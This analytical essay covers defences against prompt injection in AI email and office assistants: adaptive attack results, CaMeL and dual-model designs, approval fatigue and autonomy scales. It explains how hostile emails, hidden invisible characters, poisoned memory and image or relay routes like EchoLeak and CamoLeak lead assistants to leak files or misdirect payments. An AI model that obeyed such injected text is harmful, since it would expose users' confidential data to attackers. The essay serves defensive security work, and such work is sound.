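One reply to Nasr and colleagues is that a defence can help without stopping every attacker, because some will give up or choose another target if an attack takes longer. The researchers deliberately set this question aside because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all.

Their data partly support the reply. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack's first success took a median of 13 queries with no defence and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON raised the median from 58 to 110. The median was 37 on Meta SecAlign, compared with 14 on the Llama model it was built from. These medians leave out the scenarios that the search never solved, so they understate the extra effort the defences require. But spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching raised the median on Gemini only from 13 to 14.

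A hundred extra queries are a small obstacle to an attacker who can practise in private. He can subscribe to the same assistant, send hostile emails to his own mailbox until one works, and then send that email to many companies. The extra queries are a bigger obstacle if a company adds a filter that he can't buy or copy. He then has to test his emails on real employees, usually without seeing the assistant's answers, and every failure may alert someone. The company should still test the filter against people who know how it works, because its details may leak.

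### Whether a perfect defence is possible

Several researchers have tried to prove that no defence of this kind can be complete. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, study models that process trusted and untrusted text in the same way. They ask how reliably anyone could tell, from a model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether it came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is:

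*P* = ½ (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the representations of trusted and untrusted text differ. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution, in which case guessing whether text is trusted is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 if they never overlap. If TV were 0.98, the error rate would be at least 1%. Because untrusted text also influences the calculations that determine the model's actions, Pant and colleagues conclude that such a model can't guarantee complete protection.

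The weak point in this preprint is its claim that the representations overlap. They clearly do when text enters the model, because a word such as "the" starts with the same representation wherever it came from. But the model then combines each word with its context, and Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists through these later stages. They defend this assumption by pointing to attacks that already work. Their result also rules out only a guarantee, so it still allows for a model that fails once in a billion attempts.

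The argument does not cover systems that process the two kinds of text separately or leave permission decisions to software outside the model. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) is similarly limited. It argues that software that rewrites prompts before they reach the model can't make every output safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. It does not cover classifiers that can reject a message.

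Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could be misled by the false contexts Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, because it would still have to decide whether to believe someone claiming to be an auditor. People face the same difficulty when they receive a convincing fake invoice.

### What a vendor's claim means

Suppose a vendor tells the reviewer of the sample assistant that its model blocks 99% of prompt injections. If the vendor tested the model on a fixed set of attacks, she can infer that those attacks, and probably close copies of them, will rarely work on that version of the model. She can't infer much about new attacks, as GPT-5 Mini's results show.

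A figure from an adaptive test is more useful, provided the vendor states the number of attempts and other test conditions. She should also ask whether the test used human attackers as well as software, and what share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed with the defence switched on. Two of the classifiers in the table cut that share almost in half.

She also can't multiply the miss rates of two defences to get their combined miss rate. If each misses 1% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, together they would miss 0.01%. But an email disguised as routine business may get past both for the same reason, so the combined rate could be close to 1%.

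No test result would justify claiming that the problem is solved. A good result can lower the reviewer's estimate of how often the sample assistant will be misled, but she still has to work out what a single successful email could do.

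## Limiting what a misled assistant can do

David C of the NCSC advises developers to assume that a model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person. The harm this does depends on the software around the model, which developers control. They can narrow the assistant's permissions, prevent it from reading strangers' mail while it has access to internal files, and block the channels through which it could send data out. They can also divide the work between two models, so that the model that chooses actions never reads text written by strangers.

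### Narrower permissions

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. It limits what an attacker can take, though it doesn't make an attack less likely to mislead the model. The sample assistant can open every file the employee using it can, including files she has never heard of. Its developer could restrict searches to folders she has chosen. When she asks about a supplier's order, the host application could also limit the search to her correspondence with that supplier. The application has to set this limit before the model reads any mail, because hostile text could cause the model to widen the search.

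Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter separation in response to EchoLeak. The host application would sort sources into levels of trust and answer each question from one level only, using internal sources unless the user asks for outside ones. A stranger's email would then never be in the same model input as the internal contract its sender wanted to steal. The email could still distort an answer drawn from outside mail or expose other outsiders' messages. Employees would lose some useful answers, since checking a supplier's invoice against an internal contract requires both levels. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments to test the proposal.

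Developers can also disable the tools an assistant doesn't need. AgentDojo includes a defence in which the model lists the tools a task requires before it starts, and the software disables the rest. In *The Same Zero* (2026), this defence stopped all 576 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its ordinary work, compared with 86.6% when undefended. Only 4.3% of attacks had succeeded without the defence, so it removed a fairly small risk but also most of the agent's usefulness.

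### Content security policies and relays

A website sends its content security policy to the browser along with the page, and the browser blocks pictures, scripts and other material from any site the policy doesn't list. A strict policy can also stop the browser from running code that the model has written into an answer, which was the danger in Lenovo's chatbot.

EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak got past such policies because a browser checks only the site it contacts directly. The browser contacted an approved service, Teams or Bing, which then fetched the attacker's address from its own servers.

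Some partial repairs still let data out. Removing everything after the question mark in an address doesn't stop every leak, because the data can also sit in the part before it, as it did in EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral suggest a relay that fetches only addresses with a valid signature, but GitHub already had one, and CamoLeak got data out by choosing among addresses that GitHub had signed. For the sample assistant, showing no external pictures is simpler. The company also has to restrict the servers that process saved files, because a browser policy doesn't apply to those servers.

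### One model to plan and another to read

An assistant that sends email has an exit by design, so its developer can't simply close it. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing such an assistant into three parts:

- The privileged model takes the user's request and decides which actions to carry out. It never sees untrusted content.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools.
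- The controller is ordinary software that runs the actions and passes information between the models.

If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model has the controller fetch the message and store it under a name such as VAR1. It then requests a summary of VAR1, which the controller gets from the quarantined model and stores as VAR2. Finally, it has the controller display VAR2. The privileged model handles only the names, so an instruction in the email can't influence its choice of actions. As an exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to pass back an answer from a fixed list, such as a category, once the controller has checked that it is on the list.

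Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection is lost if even one programming mistake passes untrusted text to the privileged model. An attacker could also make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to copy private data into a website.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes another weakness. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, the privileged model correctly decides to send it, but the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in a file or message. Hostile text there can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the assistant then sends the document to the attacker.

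### How CaMeL sends Bob his file

To fix this, the same researchers built CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). It keeps the two models but records where every piece of data came from and checks that record before each action. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first defence he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees.

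Suppose the developer gives the sample assistant a send function that asks the employee to confirm any message the rules do not allow outright. She types "send Bob the file he asked for", and the planning model writes a short program:

```
message = find_latest_message("Bob")
file_name = ask_reader("Which file does he want?", message)
address = ask_reader("Where should it go?", message)
send(find_file(file_name), address)
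```

The assistant then works as follows:

1. The planning model has written the whole program from the employee's request and a list of available functions, before anything has opened her mail.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It finds the message and stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The reading model receives the message and returns a file name and an address. It has no tools, so hostile text can make it return wrong values but can't make it do anything else.
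4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. The address came from an email, so it counts as untrusted, as does anything the program derives from it.
5. Before the send function runs, the interpreter checks a rule. The file may go without confirmation only to someone in the employee's contacts who already has permission to read it. Otherwise, the assistant shows her the file name and the full address and asks whether to send it.

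Suppose a stranger has written to her under the name Bob, asked for the salary list and given his own address. The program runs as planned. Willison's original design would have sent him the list, but CaMeL stops at the rule because his address is not in her contacts. If the email also contains an instruction to forward her whole mailbox, it has no effect because the program has no line that does so.

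Computer scientists call this last protection control-flow integrity. It prevents untrusted text from adding an action to the plan, no matter how the attacker phrases his message or how often he tries. The protection against a wrong address or file depends on the rules, which somebody has to write and keep up to date.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's inventors wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises their result by saying that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and performed comparably on ordinary tasks. Later tests by other researchers also found that it stopped nearly all the attacks, but with a much larger loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

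*Kairos* (2026) compared an undefended agent with CaMeL on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) used the tasks set in a Slack workspace, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used the banking tasks. The last two papers ran CaMeL both with and without its rules switched on.

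| Test | Comparison | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kairos* | No defence | 28.3% | 87.0% |
| | CaMeL, rules on | 0.4% | 40.4% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 |
| *Language-Based Agent Control*, Claude Opus 4.7 | CaMeL, rules off | | 15 of 21 |
| | CaMeL, rules on | | 5 of 21 |
| Garby and colleagues | CaMeL, rules off | Some | About twice as many as with rules on |
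| | CaMeL, rules on | None | 18 of 48 |

CaMeL has two separate drawbacks. One is that the planning model has to write a program to handle an email or a table it has never read, and it can't change the plan if the contents are unexpected. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the effect of this on a set of multi-step professional tasks, with the rules switched off. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest. This loss may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

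The rules also stop the assistant from completing some tasks, and stronger models don't seem to reduce this problem. In the Slack tests, four recent models completed between 13 and 17 of the 21 tasks with the rules off, but only 4 to 6 with them on. Many of the tasks require moving data in ways that a secure rule has to forbid. But the tests probably overstate the problem for an office assistant, because an automated test has no employee who can approve a blocked message.

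### Follow-up work in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under one coordinator. In one task, the coordinator copied text from a website into its instructions to the agent that sent Slack messages. That agent's planning model treated the text as its user's request and sent a malicious link. Giving every agent its own CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Passing instructions and data separately between agents reduced it to zero. The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL.

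The same problem can arise when one assistant keeps notes between requests. If the interpreter tags a stranger's sentence as untrusted but saves it without the tag, the assistant may treat it as trustworthy in the next session. *SPA* (2026) extends the method to such assistants by storing the tags with the data.

CaMeL checks a rule only when the program reaches the action that the rule governs, so a long task may fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) also checks the whole program before it starts. If some path through the program would break a rule, the planning model gets a description of that path and can write a new plan. Checks that depend on actual values, such as whether Bob may read a particular file, still have to wait until the program runs.

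Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model had to prepare for every situation the agent might meet. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that can look at the screen as they go. An attacker could still influence which of the prepared steps the agent took. For example, a plan may include closing a cookie notice, so an advertisement disguised as one can get the agent to click on it.

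Garby and colleagues found errors in how CaMeL tracks sources. CaMeL tags a value when the program changes it, but a program can also reveal a secret by leaving a value unchanged. For example, a program might mark a customer as rich at the start and remove the mark only if the balance is low. If the mark remains, it reveals that the balance isn't low, but CaMeL doesn't tag it as secret. An outsider would find this hard to exploit because he doesn't write the program. But the error shows that a security guarantee depends on the software that enforces it being correct. Garby and colleagues built their own system with a machine-checked proof that its tracking has no such gaps.

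### Six patterns for building an assistant

CaMeL is an elaborate form of a more general approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an assistant so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. All six work by limiting which tasks the assistant can do.

| Pattern | What it forbids | What it prevents | Tasks it rules out |
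|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model may only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in documents can't reach the model | Summaries, and requests the developer didn't foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model may not add actions after it starts reading | Hostile text can't add an action, though it can alter the contents of a planned one | Tasks where the next step depends on what the assistant finds |
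| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | One hostile document can't affect how the assistant treats the others | Tasks that require reading several documents together |
| Dual model | The model with tools may not read untrusted content | The reading model can't carry out actions, though it can return false values | Tasks where the planner has to understand a document before deciding what to do |
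| Code, then execute | The assistant may only follow a program written in advance | The same as the dual model, for more complicated tasks | Tasks too unpredictable to program in advance |
| Context minimisation | The model that writes the answer may not see the user's original words | A typed prompt can't manipulate the final answer | Answers that depend on details the software has removed |

Map-reduce would suit an assistant that looks for invoices among a thousand files. An attacker could get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could achieve the same by sending a fake invoice. The action selector suits a shop's chatbot that only needs to direct customers to the right page, but neither design could summarise an email thread.

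Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss an assistant for email and calendars. They expect that planning its actions in advance would limit it little, because its choice of actions seldom has to depend on what a message says. An attacker could still exploit one of their example requests, in which the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. Hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up additional confidential information and encode it in the reply with invisible characters.

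### What no separation prevents

Neither CaMeL nor the dual-model design can ensure that a summary is true. The reading model may accurately report the false bank account number for the supplier in the earlier example, and reporting it involves no action that a rule could block. The host application could use CaMeL's tags to show that the number came from outside the company. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking answers that draw on external sources, which would give the employee a reason to call the supplier before paying.

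Some tasks also require the assistant to act on what a message says. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker replaces the contents of the file, the agent pays the attacker. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Garby and colleagues' system, both on this task. The researchers could have blocked them by never letting text from a file determine a payment, but then the agent couldn't have done the task. The CaMeL paper treats the same case as outside what its system is meant to prevent.

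Another of AgentDojo's tasks asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. With CaMeL's rules switched off, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any action the file named. The plan still came only from the user's request, but it gave whoever wrote the file control over every tool. The sample assistant would face the same problem if its user asked it to do whatever a colleague's email requested.

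### Human approval

When software can't determine whether an action is legitimate, the remaining option is to ask the user. Meta's Rule of Two relies on this for agents that need all three of its properties. Asking works only if the user reads the request and can recognise a bad one.

The evidence on how often people approve without checking is weak. The sources cited here offer plausible arguments and one anecdote, but none gives a rate. In 2023 Willison predicted that users would learn to click "OK" to everything as fast as possible. In 2025 he gave the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn of tired or overloaded reviewers, and *APPA* (2026) names approval fatigue as a drawback of requiring approval for every action.

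The employee's attention is likely to fade because hostile requests are rare. If she receives 20 approval requests each working day and one in 1,000 is hostile, she will see one hostile request every 50 working days on average, after approving nearly a thousand harmless ones. A company can measure how often employees miss bad requests by occasionally inserting a harmless test request with an obviously wrong recipient and counting how many employees approve it.

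Even an attentive employee can't see text hidden in invisible characters when she is asked to approve a draft, so the software should remove such characters before showing it to her. Checking a long message is also much harder when a phone or a watch reads it aloud. Approval prompts have also contained flaws, so developers need to test them as carefully as the actions that require approval.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise developers against skipping approval for messages to an employee's coworkers. These messages can't carry data out of the company, but an attacker could have the assistant ask a coworker to approve a payment or ignore a security alert. CaMeL offers a better way to reduce the number of approval requests, because its rules can depend on where a message's contents came from as well as who will receive it. The assistant could send a coworker the employee's own words without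 asking, but request approval if part of the text came from a stranger.

### Whether the guarantee is worth its price

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can be reliably secure. They would rather build agents that do less but come with security guarantees. Willison agrees that security has to come from the design, not from better detectors.

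Others think a defence has little value if it stops the assistant from doing its job. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested several defences on tasks that change as the agent works. Every defence built on GPT-4o made the agent much less useful than it was without protection, even though most had done reasonably well on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* and *Kairos* propose less restrictive systems. In their own tests, SecureClaw completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks and let four of 629 attacks through, while Kairos completed 84.6% of tasks and let 1.3% of attacks through. *APPA* reports completion rates between 64.2% and 91% and no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

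These results suggest that a developer can avoid much of CaMeL's overhead, but the systems' own designers produced them. Nasr and colleagues showed how badly a defence can perform once an attacker adapts to it. This is less of a concern for CaMeL's fixed plan, which excludes new actions however the attacker words his email. But he can still mislead the reading model and exploit any gap in the rules.

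How much these limits inconvenience the user also depends on the job. The sample assistant mostly answers questions, and its developer can block external pictures and links in those answers with little inconvenience to the employee. If the developer adds the send function, a fixed plan and a rule about recipients would let the employee send Bob his file without interruption when Bob is a known contact with access to it. The employee would have to confirm once before sending to a new customer. She could not safely tell the assistant to do whatever the next email asks while she is at lunch, because the email's sender would then choose the assistant's actions.

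## Deciding whether to give the assistant more autonomy

The sample assistant drafts replies, and its user sends them. Suppose she sends most drafts unchanged and asks the developer to let the assistant send them itself. Before agreeing, the developer should find out what a stranger's email can already make the assistant do, because a more autonomous version would read the same mailbox with the same kind of model.

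### What carries over and what grows

An autonomous agent is still a language model with software around it, and the model still receives its instructions and text from strangers as one sequence. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises advice from six government cybersecurity agencies, which list prompt injection among the weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. The agencies add that outside data sources, tools and memory give attackers more ways in.

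The developer learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a hostile email can mislead the assistant when it only drafts replies, the same email can probably mislead it when it can also send them. If no hostile email succeeds, she still knows little about attacks through tools that the drafting assistant doesn't have. The drafting assistant's results are weaker evidence if she also changes the model or moves to a design such as CaMeL, in which the planning model never reads the mail. She then has to repeat the tests.

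"More autonomy" usually means several changes at once, and they add different risks.

Giving an assistant new tools increases the harm it could do. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* reports that, in the company's early experience, most of the risk in agent systems came from their tools. Without a tool that could do something sensitive, the main danger was false information, even in complicated systems. NVIDIA counts software that displays formatted answers as a possible route for stealing data, so its view is consistent with the leaks through images in EchoLeak and SearchLeak.

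Longer tasks increase the assistant's exposure to attack because it reads more text that strangers may have written. A malicious page can also direct it to another page written by the same attacker.

Memory lets an attack outlast the task. Su, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents*, describe an agent's memory at step *t* as:

*m*ₜ = *F*(*m*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

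Here *m*ₜ₋₁ is the previous memory, *a*ₜ₋₁ is the agent's last action and *o*ₜ is what it has just observed. Each memory builds on the one before, so a poisoned note carries over from one task to the next. Jha and colleagues found that existing defences check a note only when the agent saves it.

Removing approval takes away a chance to stop a misled model from acting, though it doesn't make the model easier to mislead. The developer can make these four changes separately and should test after each one, so that she knows which change caused a new failure.

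### How often a hijacking would happen

Suppose, using invented figures, that one in every 10,000 outside items the assistant reads is hostile, and that 1% of hostile items hijack it, meaning that it follows the instructions they contain. The expected number of hijackings is the number of outside items read multiplied by these two rates.

If a company's assistants carry out 100,000 tasks a month and read one outside item for each, the result is:

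100,000 × 1 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.1

The company can expect about one hijacking every ten months. If the assistants read 50 items for each task, it can expect about five a month:

100,000 × 50 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 5

The model is no easier to mislead in the second case. To get back to 0.1, the developer would have to reduce the success rate from 1% to 0.02%.

These averages hold even if attacks come in groups, as long as the two rates are right. The chance of at least one hijacking in a month depends much more on how the attacks are spread. If they are independent, it rises from about 10% to over 99%. If one attacker sends the same successful email to every employee, the company might go several months without a hijacking and then have dozens in one month.

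Both the share of hostile text and the success rate of attacks may change when the assistant reads more. Search results may contain a larger share of hostile text than an inbox does, because attackers can write pages for assistants to find. But one hostile paragraph among 50 documents may influence the model less than it would alone. The developer should therefore measure the success rate with inputs of realistic length instead of reusing the figure for a single email.

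The calculation also leaves out how much harm each hijacking does. Five misleading summaries a month may be tolerable when employees check the original messages, but five confidential files sent to strangers would not be.

### Three stages for the sample assistant

On the scale of Jha and colleagues, the drafting assistant resembles L2. Sending after approval would resemble L3, and sending alone L4. Different findings should stop the developer at each stage:

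| Stage | What is new | Findings that should block it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Nothing | An invented code from the mailbox reaches the reviewer's server, or the assistant saves a stranger's text as a note without asking |
| Sending after approval | The assistant has permission to send | A message can leave without approval or differ from the approved one, or employees often approve test messages with obviously wrong recipients |
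| Sending alone | Nobody reads a message before it leaves | A hostile email can change the recipient, attachments or contents, and no rule outside the model stops it |

The drafting assistant has to pass the first row even if it never gets a send function, because data can leak through an image without one. If the assistant repeats a false bank account number in a draft, it shouldn't be allowed to send messages on its own, because a supplier or customer could receive the number before anyone at the company sees it. This failure doesn't have to block the drafting stage if employees check payment details elsewhere.

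Letting the assistant send email after approval gives it permission to send, even though the employee still presses a button. Only a check in the host application then prevents it from sending too early. Jha and colleagues warn that an approval prompt can fail if a command or file changes between approval and execution. Similarly, if the application fetches a shared file again after the employee approves an email, it may attach a version that someone has since edited. The reviewer can test for this by changing the attachment just after approval. To prevent it, the application can store the approved message with its attachments and send exactly that copy.

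After employees have spent some months approving the assistant's messages, the developer may want to remove the approval step because of the assistant's good record. Suppose employees have approved 30,000 messages and later checks found nothing wrong with any of them. Dividing three by the number of messages gives an approximate upper limit on the error rate, so fewer than one in 10,000 messages is likely to be bad under the same conditions, which is good evidence about ordinary mistakes.

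A clean record is poor evidence that an assistant can resist attacks. If it handled 30,000 messages, each drawing on one outside item, and one item in 10,000 was hostile, it would have faced only about three attacks. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, a clean record would be almost certain. Even with a 20% chance, all three would fail about half the time. The decision to stop requiring approval should therefore depend on how the assistant handles deliberate attacks by people who know how it works, and on rules that hold even when an attack succeeds.

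One successful attack should be enough to rule out letting the assistant send messages on its own if only the model could have stopped it. The attacker can try again, and no employee will see the message before it goes out. If a rule in ordinary software blocks the message, for example because the recipient isn't a known contact with access to the file, the developer can fix the test case and continue.

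She doesn't have to allow every kind of message at once. The assistant could start by sending known suppliers a fixed message confirming that their emails have arrived. This message contains nothing from the mailbox, so a hijacked assistant could leak little through it. Replies that the model writes itself, and messages with attachments, would still need approval.

The developer must also decide what starts a task. An assistant that sends mail only when the employee asks still runs on request. If it runs whenever mail arrives, a stranger can start it as often as he likes, and it will read messages the employee would have ignored. Letting incoming mail start the assistant is a larger change than removing the approval button and needs its own test.

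### How researchers relate threats to autonomy

Jha and colleagues rated the worst consequence of each of 21 threats at their six autonomy levels, L0 to L5. A score of 1 means that a flaw can get no further than a suggestion, 2 that it can enter the project's files, 3 that it can run on a developer's machine or build server, and 4 that it can reach shared systems and users. Prompt injection scores 1 at L0 and L1, 2 at L2, 3 at L3, and 4 at L4 and L5. At L3, 14 of the 21 threats score 3 because the agent runs commands. The other seven, such as insecure code that the model writes by mistake, stay at 2 until L4, where people no longer review every change before release.

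These ratings are Jha and colleagues' judgement of the studies they surveyed, and the pattern follows partly from how they defined L3 and L4. A reviewer can use the ratings to consider what could go wrong, but not to estimate how likely it is. She also can't use them to compare two L4 products, because the researchers think every threat can reach production at that level.

Su and colleagues compared traditional AI programs, language models on their own, and agents at eight points of attack, such as memory and tools. They rated agents as high risk at all eight and language models as high risk at one, planning and reasoning. These ratings aren't based on measured rates, although Su and colleagues say the comparison quantifies how threats change. On their separate five-level scale, memory, multi-step planning and tools all bring new risks at level 3, so readers can't tell from the scale which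 of the three matters most.

Their mathematical model does separate the three. In a constrained Markov decision process, an agent chooses actions to earn as much reward as possible while keeping each kind of cost within a limit:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ *C*ᵢ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)] ≤ *d*ᵢ

At step *t*, the agent is in state *s*ₜ and takes action *a*ₜ. *R* is the reward, *C*ᵢ is one kind of cost, such as disclosing private data, and *d*ᵢ is the limit on that cost. The factor γ gives later steps less weight, and E means the average over all possible outcomes. In this model, memory adds possible states, tools add possible actions, and planning changes how one state leads to the next.

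A developer can use this model as a checklist, naming the new cost and setting a limit on it whenever she adds a capability. But the limit applies to the average cost, while an attacker looks for the situation where the cost is highest. The model also covers only the costs that someone thought to include.

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) divides agents into three levels: those that reason, those that act through tools, and those that work with other agents. It places indirect prompt injection at the first level because the weakness lies in how the model reads, although the damage appears at the second, when the agent uses its tools. This is close to the argument that the weakness remains when an assistant is given more autonomy.

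Their table of earlier research supports the point, although they don't discuss how. The 2023 study by Greshake and colleagues appears at the first level as a temporary error in reasoning and at the third as an infection that spreads between systems. Both results came from the same weakness, but the infection also required an application that could send email.

A false summary can harm its reader even if the agent takes no action, so Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they write that an injection has its effect only once an agent acts. They cite an attack success rate of up to 47.7% against GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark. This shows that injected text could make an agent misuse tools, but GPT-4o is now an old model, and the figure doesn't compare levels of autonomy.

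*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws the strongest conclusion, which is stated in its title. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news, then considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values. They found both risks and benefits for some values, such as efficiency, but concluded that the risks to privacy, safety and security rise as people give up control.

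Mitchell and colleagues' security argument depends on who writes the code. At the first four of their five levels of autonomy, developers decide which functions exist and can block communication with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes and runs new code, so it can create a leak that no developer foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that keep some human control.

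The paper's conclusion is hard to apply because its criteria for the fifth level are inconsistent. The table includes any system that creates and runs new code, but the introduction requires the system to do so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent in a sandbox meets the table's criterion but perhaps not the introduction's. The same is true of an office assistant with a code interpreter, which many people would hardly call autonomous.

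They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports human control when people can check what a system reports against a separate source. An employee who approves a message after reading only the assistant's summary has no separate source to check it against.

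All four comparisons of autonomy levels are ratings or arguments, not measurements of one assistant at different levels. The developer of the sample assistant could measure this in a test mailbox by sending the same hostile emails to the assistant at all three stages and recording how often it followed their instructions and how often they caused harm. If the inheritance argument is right, the assistant should follow the instructions about as often at each stage, but harm should become more frequent. If the rate at which it follows them changes, the send function or the longer task has made the model itself easier or harder to mislead.

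### Predictable steps and approved steps

NVIDIA uses levels to describe how well a developer can predict a system's steps:

- **Level 0:** one request causes one call to one model.
- **Level 1:** the system makes several calls in a fixed order.
- **Level 2:** the model chooses between routes at fixed points, and the developer can list every route.
- **Level 3:** the model decides freely which tools to use, and may repeat steps or change its plan.

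At level 3, the number of possible routes grows exponentially. An agent that chooses one of five tools at each of ten steps has nearly ten million possible sequences (5¹⁰), far too many to check individually. NVIDIA says that a higher level makes it harder for the developer to work out where untrusted text can go, but does not by itself mean more risk.

The difference between this scale and the others becomes clear if the sample assistant always finds a message, drafts a reply and sends it, in that order and without approval. Judging by the published definitions, it would probably rank as follows:

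| Scale | What makes a level higher | Where this assistant would rank |
|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues | Fewer approvals by a person | L4, on a scale from L0 to L5 |
| Su and colleagues | More memory, planning, tools and self-revision | Level 2 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Acting, then working with other agents | Level 2 of 3 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Less human control over what the program does | Third of five |
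| NVIDIA | Less predictable steps | Level 1, on a scale from 0 to 3 |

A vendor could truthfully call this product "level 1" even though nobody checks its emails. A buyer should ask which scale the vendor means, what the product can do without approval, and whether its steps are fixed.

NVIDIA's scale is the most useful of the five for choosing a defence. At level 1, the developer can trace the data by hand and reorder the steps so that untrusted text never reaches a sensitive tool. For example, the host application could take the recipient's address from the employee's contacts before the model reads any mail. At level 2, she can list the routes and look for any that carry untrusted text into a sensitive tool.

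At level 3, rearranging the steps is usually impossible. NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data when the system retrieves it and using taint tracing. Taint tracing marks a task once it has received untrusted data, then blocks sensitive tools or asks for approval. Cleaning is the weaker method for email because attacks that look like ordinary business can get past the detectors. Taint tracing doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but an assistant that reads outside mail in almost every task will ask for approval almost every time.

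### What governments advise

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced guidance on adopting AI agents, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, the agencies advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, and not to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Until security practices and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes suitable tasks as repetitive, well defined and low risk.

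In August, the UK's NCSC urged organisations to sandbox autonomous agents, supervise them and tightly control their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*). This advice supports testing the sample assistant in stages, but the company still has to judge which of its tasks are low risk.

A useful test is whether an employee can undo what the assistant does. She can delete a bad draft, but she can't reliably recall an email once it has left the company. Holding each message for an hour would help only if somebody checked the queue. By this standard, filing mail in folders is a better first task than sending it, as long as the assistant can't delete anything and the employee can undo its changes.

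### Reasons to go ahead sooner

Strict permissions could make some autonomy safe before anyone solves prompt injection, so developers who have them shouldn't have to wait for a solution. NVIDIA says that even a fully autonomous system may carry relatively little risk if it has no sensitive tools and something checks its output before use. CaMeL's fixed plan goes further by preventing a hostile email from adding an action.

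This objection is right about actions that the rules cover, so the reviewer can assume that the model will follow a hostile email and test whether the rules still prevent harm. The confused deputy problem remains, however. Jha and colleagues point out that a fixed permission allows the same action whether a developer requested it or hostile text triggered it. They suggest deriving permissions from each task and giving the agent credentials that expire quickly, but they still list the underlying problem as unsolved.

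A narrow autonomous tool can also be safer than a reactive assistant with wide access. Suppose a tool sorts every incoming email into one of five folders without asking anyone. It reads many more hostile emails than the sample assistant, but it can't display pictures, write replies or open other files. An attacker who hijacks it can at worst put a message in the wrong folder, which could still matter if the message were urgent. Microsoft 365 Copilot acted only after a user asked it a question, yet an attacker could use the EchoLeak vulnerability to take confidential documents from it.

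A company should therefore not rank its products by autonomy alone, but it still has reason to review an upgrade, because the inheritance argument is about a single assistant that keeps its current access and gains new powers. If the developer also narrows the assistant's access, the new version may be safer overall, and the tests should show this.

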